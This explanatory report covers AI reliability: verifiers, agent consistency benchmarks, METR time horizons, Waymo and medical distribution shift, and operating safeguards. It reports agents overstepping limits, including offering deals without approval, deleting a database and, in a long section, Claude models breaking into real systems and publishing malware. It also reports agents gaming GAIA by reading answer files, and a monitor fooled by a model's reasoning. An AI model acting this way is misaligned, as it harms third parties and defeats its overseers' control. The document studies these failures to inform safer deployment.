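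The instructions for checking made a large difference. Bohnet and colleagues told the model to go through the plan one action at a time, check each action's preconditions and write out the resulting situation. On problems with up to seven blocks, this raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. When they asked the model only to verify the plan with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 57.5%. Most of the remaining mistakes were bad plans that the model accepted.

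Planning suits external verification because the problem states all the rules. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic and factual questions. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from a different family check them. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

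This may be because newer models already check their work while solving a problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Another round of checking by the same model may therefore add little. Training models to check their work can still be useful. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that small models trained only to check their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them.

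Frontier models are fairly good at checking difficult mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts marked 1,860 steps in answers that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to olympiad problems. GPT-5 scored 86.5% at judging the steps, averaging its accuracy on correct and incorrect ones. Weaker models accepted almost every step. The three models that wrote the answers were usually better at judging steps than at writing correct ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own work.

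A model used as a verifier can also be brittle. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that one prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy at checking proofs by 27.3%. Smaller open models were more likely than frontier models to accept flawed proofs, whichever prompt the researchers used.

A model can also write the checking program. Gundawar and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo could write critics as good as the benchmark's own after small corrections, such as fixing how the code called a function. But they had told it what each critic should check. *VerifierBench* (October 2026) had 19 newer models write verifiers for tasks done by AI agents. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1, where 100 means perfect agreement with the correct judgments. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3%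 of invalid ones. Even the model whose verifiers rejected the most invalid solutions accepted 3.7% of them, nearly twice the 2% assumed in the calculation above.

### Tasks with and without a verifier

Verification works best for mathematical proofs written in a formal language, where each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A proof checker tests every step, and Stroebl and colleagues classify it as an oracle because any proof it accepts is valid. It is also nearly complete, since it will accept any correct proof that is detailed enough, given enough time. People still need to confirm that the formal theorem means what they intended.

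Software is harder to verify because tests cover only some of the inputs a program may receive. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that such tests can accept faulty programs and reject correct ones.

No program can determine whether medical advice will leave a patient better off. Software can block some bad advice by comparing a dose with a safe limit or a drug with the patient's allergies, but it can't confirm that the diagnosis is right. Even if the patient recovers, nobody sees what would have happened under different advice.

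Negotiation has a similar problem. A program can confirm that an offer is within a client's budget, but whether the offer is good depends on what the other side would have accepted, which the other side has reason to hide.

Kambhampati and colleagues allow for tasks like these by having each critic, human or automated, certify only that it found no problem. They compare this to NASA mission planning, where specialists each approve a plan from their own perspective. Language models can also act as critics of style and preferences. But this kind of approval guarantees much less. For example, a program that checks doses would approve a safe dose of the wrong drug.

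Balcan and colleagues propose training verifiers on expert judgments where formal checking is impossible. They argue that in law and medicine, accepting bad reasoning is usually worse than rejecting good reasoning, because later steps build on the bad reasoning, whereas the model can try again after a rejection. Trained verifiers also face distribution shift. The model changes its answers in response to the verifier, which may then have to judge answers unlike any it was trained on.

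### Whether a verifier makes the model's brittleness unimportant

If a verifier is sound and its rules cover everything that matters, the model's brittleness can't cause the system to return a wrong answer, but it can still prevent the system from finding a correct one. With feedback from a sound verifier, GPT-4 solved 87% of ordinary Blocks World problems but only 8% of those with Mystery names. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a perfect verifier, later solved 91.5% of the ordinary problems and 37.3% of the Mystery ones. No invalid plan counted as a solution in either case, but most of the Mystery problems remained unsolved. Letting the system make more attempts is practical for a mathematician who can wait, but not for a robot that needs a plan immediately.

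If the verifier accepts some incorrect answers, the model's brittleness also makes the accepted answers less accurate. Suppose a distribution shift reduces the share of correct proposals from 10% to 1%, while the verifier still accepts every correct answer and 2% of incorrect ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct then falls from 85% to 34%. The verifier also accepts fewer proposals overall, 3.0% instead of 11.8%, so developers who track the acceptance rate could notice that something has changed.

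## How reliably AI agents repeat their successes

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, over many steps to complete a task. When a verifier can reject a bad plan or proof before anyone acts on it, one success in three attempts may be enough. The same rate is poor for an agent that writes to customers, because its emails reach them as soon as it sends them.

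Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *CoworkerBench*, tested how reliably agents repeat their successes by giving them a day's work in simulated organizations. In one task, the agent runs a television station's schedule and has to move a local show. An advertiser's contract in the agent's files implies that the sales manager must approve any replacement slot before the advertiser hears of it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did the same workday three times and passed once. The other two times, it offered the advertiser airtime without approval, and in one of those runs it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had already received it.

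GPT-6.2 Astra was the best agent in the study. It solved 68.2% of the 100 tasks on a single run, 84.0% at least once in three runs and 50.0% all three times. If its chance of success had been 68.2% on every task, it would have solved about 97% at least once and 32% all three times. Its failures were therefore partly concentrated in particular tasks, but it solved about a third of the tasks in some runs and not others.

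### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure reliability. It uses four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files or running code. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest.

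The table lists their twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the group posts its results online.

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Types of action | Whether runs use the same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
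| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether runs cost about the same | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Altered interfaces | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Paraphrases | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
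| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations were | 0.39–0.88 |

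Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only by the Brier score. The average excludes safety because a good overall score could hide a rare disaster.

Each agent attempted every task five times. If pₜ is the share of successful runs on task t, and there are T tasks, outcome consistency is:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all the runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. Failing every time counts as perfect consistency, because the measure is meant to be separate from accuracy. An agent with a 10% chance of success is therefore rated as consistent as one with a 90% chance.

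| Chance of success per run | Consistency | Average score from five runs | Five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 3.1% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 59.0% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 95.1% |

The third column is higher than the second because five runs sometimes agree by luck. Even an agent that succeeds or fails at random scores 0.20 on average, so the published scores make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are.

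For robustness, the formula compares accuracy under a disturbance with normal accuracy:

R = min(disturbed accuracy / normal accuracy, 1)

An agent that falls from 80% without the disturbance to 72% with it scores 0.9. The score is capped at 1, even if the agent does better with the disturbance. Below the cap, the score equals 1 minus the relative drop used for the planning problems.

### How the researchers disturbed the agents

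To simulate unreliable tools, Rabanser and colleagues put a program between the agent and its tools that triggers a fault in 20% of calls. The most common faults are timeouts, server errors and messages that the agent has made too many requests. But according to the published pseudocode, the program then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent receives an error only if all three retries fail:

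0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

Only about 2% of calls therefore reach the agent as errors. An agent that makes ten calls would get at least one error in about 19% of runs.

Altered interfaces give the agent the same information in a different format. In τ-bench, a field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and the program wraps the whole reply in an extra layer. The agent must also use the new names when it calls a tool, and the program translates them back, so the airline's database stays the same.

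OpenAI's GPT-4o paraphrased each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One published example is a request for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and continues with a question about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

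### Results by dimension

All 15 agents had lower overall consistency scores (0.69 to 0.84) than robustness scores (0.84 to 0.99). The two scales measure different things, so the size of the gap means little, but an agent can still get a different result when it repeats a task under identical conditions.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could to avoid random word choices, but rounding errors and the load on the developer's servers can still change a model's output. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so their runs also included some random word choices. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

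Most agents handled tool faults and altered interfaces well. They had more difficulty with paraphrased instructions, especially on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline's booking system allows few valid actions, so a slight misreading has little effect. On the open web, the same misreading can lead an agent to run an entirely different search.

Newer models are better at estimating how often they succeed overall. They have improved much less at telling which tasks they got right, and on GAIA some recent models have become worse at it. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence after every task is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check.

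Newer models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in τ-bench. Another language model judged the violations, so any mistakes it made would affect the safety scores.

### Later models and corrections

The group's first results, from early 2026, covered 14 models. The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton reports that all the new models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but that their reliability rose much more slowly. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

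Four readers had meanwhile found a mistake in the formula for outcome consistency. It divided one estimate of the variation between runs by another that was always smaller, so any task with mixed results got a negative score, which the program raised to 0. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five scored 0 on that task, the same as one that succeeded in two. The corrected formula gives the first agent 0.36 and the second 0.04.

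*New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's announcement of the group's first results, reported outcome consistency ranging from 30% to 75%. Tasks with mixed results received no credit, so those figures are the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. They are still informative, but comparing them with the corrected scores does not show that agents have become more consistent.

The group also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The answers were in a folder that the agents could open, file names revealed which benchmark they were taking, and some agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The researchers fixed all three problems. They also repaired a fault that had made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail. Failing a task every time counts as consistent, so the fault may have raised the old consistency scores while lowering accuracy.

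### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, so more accurate agents are nearly always more reliable. Reliability can still lag behind accuracy, however, because the correlation doesn't measure how much reliability rises. The least accurate agent solved 16.7% of tasks and had a reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate solved 80.0% and had a reliability of 0.85. Accuracy was 63 points higher and reliability 16 points higher, about a quarter as much.

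The scale exaggerates how far reliability lags behind accuracy. Even a very inaccurate agent can have high reliability, and no agent can score above 1, so reliability has less room to rise. It is fairer to compare how much each measure's shortfall from a perfect score shrank. Between the same two agents, the failure rate fell from 83.3% to 20.0%, a factor of about 4, while the shortfall in reliability fell from 0.31 to 0.15, a factor of about 2. On this scale, reliability improved about half as fast as accuracy.

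The correlation also overstates how much reliability comes with accuracy, because most of it comes from predictability.

| Dimension | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predictability | 0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.31 |

Part of the first figure results from how the measure is defined. The Brier score used here is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If an agent always reports full confidence, its score equals its accuracy, so it becomes more "predictable" whenever it solves more tasks, even if it gets no better at judging when it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence among the agents on τ-bench, so this effect probably explains much of the correlation.

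With predictability left out, the average of consistency and robustness has a correlation of about 0.55 with accuracy, but this average rises by only about 0.05 as accuracy goes from 20% to 80%. Robustness to paraphrased instructions alone has a correlation of about 0.12 with accuracy. With 15 agents, neither this correlation nor the one for robustness as a whole is distinguishable from zero. When instructions were reworded, the most accurate agent and one that solved only 27.9% of tasks both kept 90% of their accuracy, though the most accurate agent still solved far more of the reworded tasks.

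The group's claim that reliability lags therefore holds up on these two benchmarks. In their announcement, Rabanser and colleagues list ways they could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective. Reliability may also be rising fast, even if more slowly than accuracy, since a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Finally, unpredictable failures might stop mattering if accuracy became high enough, which they think would mean between 99.9% and 99.999% for high-stakes autonomous work.

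Two benchmarks with one agent design each are too few to establish a general law, especially when one has only 26 tasks, so that a single task changes accuracy by almost four points. Two other studies, which disturb agents much more, show that the results for tool faults are particularly narrow.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) made up to 60% of tool calls fail or slow down. At the highest setting, about 42% of calls returned an error, roughly twenty times the share that reached the agents in the Princeton tests. The share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three runs hardly changed, but the share they solved in all three fell sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best and still solved 56.5% of tasks every time.

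*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary tasks with versions that contained added hazards. The success rate of the five strongest models fell 46.6 points, from 92.9% to 46.3%, while that of the five weakest fell 24.5 points. The strongest models had more points to lose, but they still failed about half the time on the hazardous tasks. The rankings also changed, with GPT-6 Astra placing fifth on the ordinary tasks and first on the hazardous ones.

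In that study, GPT-5.6 solved 93% of the ordinary tasks in one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous ones even with the best of four attempts counted. The two studies' results probably differ because an agent can get past a temporary error by trying again, whereas a hazard built into the task is still there on the next attempt. Fault robustness close to 1 in the Princeton tests is therefore weak evidence of how agents handle worse conditions.

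By contrast, agents show poor repeatability in every test that measures it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of computer-use tasks. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times.

### How task length changes with the success rate

The evaluation organization METR measures an AI agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, using a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which this predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

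In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

The horizon is much shorter at a higher success rate. METR's figures for GPT-5, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed on LessWrong, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. If the curve has the usual logistic form, the chance of success on a task of length t is:

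P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply that b is about 0.81, and the same curve gives rough values for other success rates.

| Success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | About 9 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99% | About 30 seconds (extrapolated) |

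METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as those that take 30. A small change in an agent's success rate can therefore move its horizon a long way within that range, which includes GPT-5's 80% horizon. The extrapolated figures are therefore useful only as a sign of how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

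METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If the ratio between them is still about 5.5, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours.

Similar growth rates also mean that reliability on any fixed task keeps improving. Suppose an agent completes a task half the time, horizons double every 3.6 months and the curve keeps GPT-5's shape. New agents would reach 80% on that task after about 9 months and 99% after about two and a half years. Reliability would still lag on the much longer tasks people would be giving agents by then. The lag that Rabanser and colleagues describe is therefore compatible with rapid improvement on the tasks agents do today.

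A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could rely on it for some fairly long ones.

The trend in time horizons is better established than the individual estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, reports that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every change of method. However, errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

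METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they come with clear instructions and a program can usually score the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. This is one commentator's calculation, and it compares actual work with projected horizons that METR did not measure. But a gap that large suggests an agent's record on METR's tasks is a poor guide to how long a job it can handle in an office.

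METR's November tests included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Knowing when to hold back

Unreliable agents would be easier to use if they could tell when they were likely to be wrong, but capability doesn't guarantee that they can. The most accurate agent in the Princeton tracker scored 0.54 on discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence after a task distinguishes its successes from its failures. That is barely above the 0.5 that random confidence ratings would score.

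Newer models show the same weakness on factual questions. The firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, in which a model can decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

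A more knowledgeable model can therefore give more wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest, while another answers 600 correctly and guesses wrong on 11% of the rest. The first gives 177 wrong answers and the second gives 44. The first is more useful to someone who can check the answers, but anyone who can't may be better off with the second.

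These rates come from factual questions, so they don't show how often the same models would act on a guess as agents. CoworkerBench comes closer to measuring this, because 28.6% of its checks require the agent to refrain from something, such as making a promise or sharing a secret. When models reasoned for longer, they failed 30% less often on checks that required an action, but only 10% less often on checks that forbade one. Barres and colleagues also found that a broad index of general capability had a correlation of 0.30 with how well models kept confidences, and of 0.87 with how they did on all the other checks.

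Strong models don't necessarily guess, however. Gemini 4 Carbon had just taken first place in Artificial Analysis's general ranking when the firm measured its rate at 11%. Developers can evidently build a highly capable model that usually declines to answer when it doesn't know, but some of the most capable models don't do this.

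## Using capable but brittle systems in open settings

An open setting is a place of use whose inputs and conditions nobody can list in advance, such as a public road, a hospital or the internet. The case for caution about using brittle systems there, however capable they are, has four steps:

1. In an open setting, a system will sometimes meet conditions that nobody tested.
2. A good test score does not limit how often it fails in those conditions.
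3. As systems improve, people give them more tasks and wider permissions.
4. The total harm from their failures can therefore rise while their error rate falls.

### More tasks at a lower error rate

If a system attempts N tasks, fails on a share p of them and does an average amount of harm h with each failure, the total expected harm is:

N × p × h

A system that fails on 2% of 10,000 tasks causes 200 failures. Its successor may fail on only 0.5%, but if people give it 100,000 tasks, it causes 500. If the successor can also access a company's payments as well as its calendar, and each failure does twice as much harm on average, the total harm is five times that of the first system.

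The robotaxi company Waymo shows how quickly exposure can grow. According to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that fall. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At two million miles a week, a situation that arises once in a million miles comes up about twice a week, while someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it about once a century. After a Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus, NHTSA concluded from the system's mileage that similar incidents had probably happened already.

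The 500 failures are not necessarily a net loss, though. If people would otherwise have done all 100,000 tasks and failed on 2% of them, they would have caused 2,000 failures. Harm caused by AI systems can rise as they improve, but whether total harm rises depends on who would have done the work instead, and how well.

### How many successful trials are enough

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough successful trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

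n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If one trial fails, the last figure rises to about 47,400.

Some industries aim for much lower error rates. US aviation regulators have a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note. Confirming that by testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error, or 1,000 aircraft flying around the clock for more than 340 years. Engineers must also work out how a system could fail, as nuclear regulators do by modeling thousands of possible faults in a reactor. That is harder for a neural network, because nobody wrote down its method.

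The trial counts also apply only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose one use in 1,000 involves a condition the test left out. The system could pass all 30,000 trials and still fail every time that condition arises, which would make its overall failure rate ten times the limit testers thought they had established.

Sampling the condition at its natural rate helps only a little, because it would appear in about 30 of the 30,000 trials, and 30 successes there rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%. Testers need to seek out rare conditions, but they can do this only for the ones they think of.

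### Driverless cars in unusual conditions

Waymo calculates that, through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reached the same general conclusion from an earlier period, counting 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

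However, Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where several of the company's recent problems happened. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents with closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. None involved a collision or an injury. Another Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic.

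California barred Waymo from its freeways on November 11. Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Distribution shift is a likely cause, because when part of a familiar road is closed, a car should no longer follow the lane markings there, even though they may look the same as before.

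A different fault appeared in April 2026, when an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into standing water. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the car slows but does not stop after detecting a lane that may be too flooded to cross. The fault was therefore in how the car responded to the hazard, not in whether it could recognize it, so training the system on more pictures of floods would not necessarily fix the problem.

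The school-bus problem is harder to classify, because a stopped bus with flashing lights is not an unusual sight and unfamiliarity is therefore a weaker explanation. Waymo updated its software in late 2025, but the NTSB, which investigates US transportation accidents, is examining incidents in Austin from January 2026 and has not yet determined the cause. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most known incidents came after the date on which Waymo said the fix was fully in place. This shows that the fix was incomplete, though it may still have helped, since the period after it was longer and the cars drove far more miles.

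These failures are compatible with Waymo's crash record, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still mishandle situations that most drivers manage. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so they don't appear in crash statistics. Anyone who judged the cars by those statistics alone would learn of such a weakness only after it had caused a crash.

### A tumor detector at a new hospital

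In the medical example, Miller and colleagues' tumor test, some models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals did no better than chance at a new one. Distribution shift, in the form of different staining and equipment, clearly caused the drop. The models were research systems, so the result shows how much accuracy a model can lose at a new hospital, but not how often hospitals run into the problem.

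A hospital could detect a loss of accuracy that large by testing the model on just 100 local images with known diagnoses. A model with a true accuracy of 95% would usually score between about 91% and 99%, and one with a true accuracy of 75% would usually score between about 66% and 84%. A hospital that installed the model without such a check would be setting it up incorrectly.

Using a model on new patients can cause problems even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it flags 90% of samples with a tumor and 5% of healthy ones, and a specialist clinic and a screening program each send it 1,000 samples.

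| | Specialist clinic | Screening program |
|---|---|---|
| Samples with a tumor | 200 | 20 |
| Tumors flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy samples flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Flags that are correct | 82% | 27% |

This is label shift, in which the proportions of the correct answers change. Doctors who had learned at the clinic to trust the model's flags would be wrong about nearly three in four of them in the screening program. Besides retraining the model, the program could order a second test after every flag or require stronger evidence before the model raises one.

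### Claude models on the real internet

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. In these tests, a model has to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Anthropic had not told the models which systems were off limits. It had told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed.

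| Model | How it described its targets | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Part of the exercise | Gained control of an outsider's machine and read personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Downloaded and deleted user records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed |
| Internal research model | Simulated, then real | Broke into a company's application, then stopped |

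Anthropic at first called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. In September, after a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received from its tools, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion from about 1% of them during the incident.

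The researchers also replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, adding evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, much as it had without the evidence. Only an explicit statement that it was connected to a live public host stopped it from publishing the software by the original route.

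Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company 69% of the time. That rate fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator forbade it directly.

Distribution shift may have contributed. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one is usually right. Anthropic suggests this could bias models toward the same conclusion elsewhere, although it found no definitive root cause. It had also never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

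The configuration error explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they carried on. A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) supports this reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

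The two sets of tests also show how much a failure rate depends on what testers sample. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. In the AISI test, the rate was about 1 in 5. If Anthropic had checked only 3,000 of its runs, picked at random, it would have had an 88% chance of missing all six.

### Operating safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to restrict where and when a system operates. Waymo currently handles closed freeway lanes by keeping its cars off freeways, and after the flood it tightened the weather limits on its service. Such limits work only if someone can tell in time that the system is about to cross them, and a road can flood while a car is already on it. Staying off freeways also doesn't avoid every construction zone, since city streets have them too.

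Releasing a system in stages exposes fewer people while developers look for faults. Waymo begins with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Rare faults can still go undetected at every stage. A fault that appears on average once in 10 million miles has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the first million. If the fleet later drove two million miles a week, the fault would appear about every five weeks.

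Developers can also monitor whether inputs are drifting away from the training data. Seegmiller and Preum did this for chatbot requests by automatically comparing samples of 1,000 prompts, without grading any answers. As later requests grew less like those in the training data, the models' results got worse. Developers can use a measure like this to learn that their users have changed, but not to identify which request will go wrong. Detection alone also isn't enough to prevent failures, as when Waymo's car detected the flooded lane and Mythos 5 briefly recognized the real internet.

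A system that encounters something unfamiliar also needs a safe way to abstain. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to quit, but another configuration error had disabled the quit command. It tried to give up seven more times and also broke into an outsider's machine. Quitting safely is even harder for a self-driving car, because stopping in a freeway lane can be as dangerous as continuing to drive.

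Developers have commercial reasons not to train models to give up easily. Anthropic built training tasks that rewarded a model only for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazier. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

Failures do less harm when an AI system's actions can be reversed. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. Backups and spending limits would have reduced the harm from these mistakes. But nobody can take back personal data once an agent has leaked it. The registry that hosted Mythos 5's malicious software removed it within an hour, but 15 systems had already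 installed it.

If an agent does 100,000 tasks a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 417 people working eight hours a day. Checking a random 5% would catch only about 25 of the 500 failures in the earlier example. Reviewers could catch more by concentrating on risky tasks, but as the reliability tests showed, an agent's own confidence may be little help in finding them.

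Other models can check the agent's work, although they may make the same mistakes. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Two checks that each miss 10% of failures will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they miss the same failures. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can halt a run, reliably catch the behavior in these incidents, but the company built them after it knew what had gone wrong.

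In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, argues that fully autonomous systems have never really existed in safety-critical work. According to Dietterich, people always have to build an organization around the automation to watch it and find its faults, which is part of the cost of running it. Dietterich doubts that consumers will want to pay that cost for AI agents. Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen puts more of the blame on people who design agents and their surroundings badly. The two views are compatible, since a company that has to pay for monitoring also has a reason to design its systems better.

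### The EU's robustness requirement

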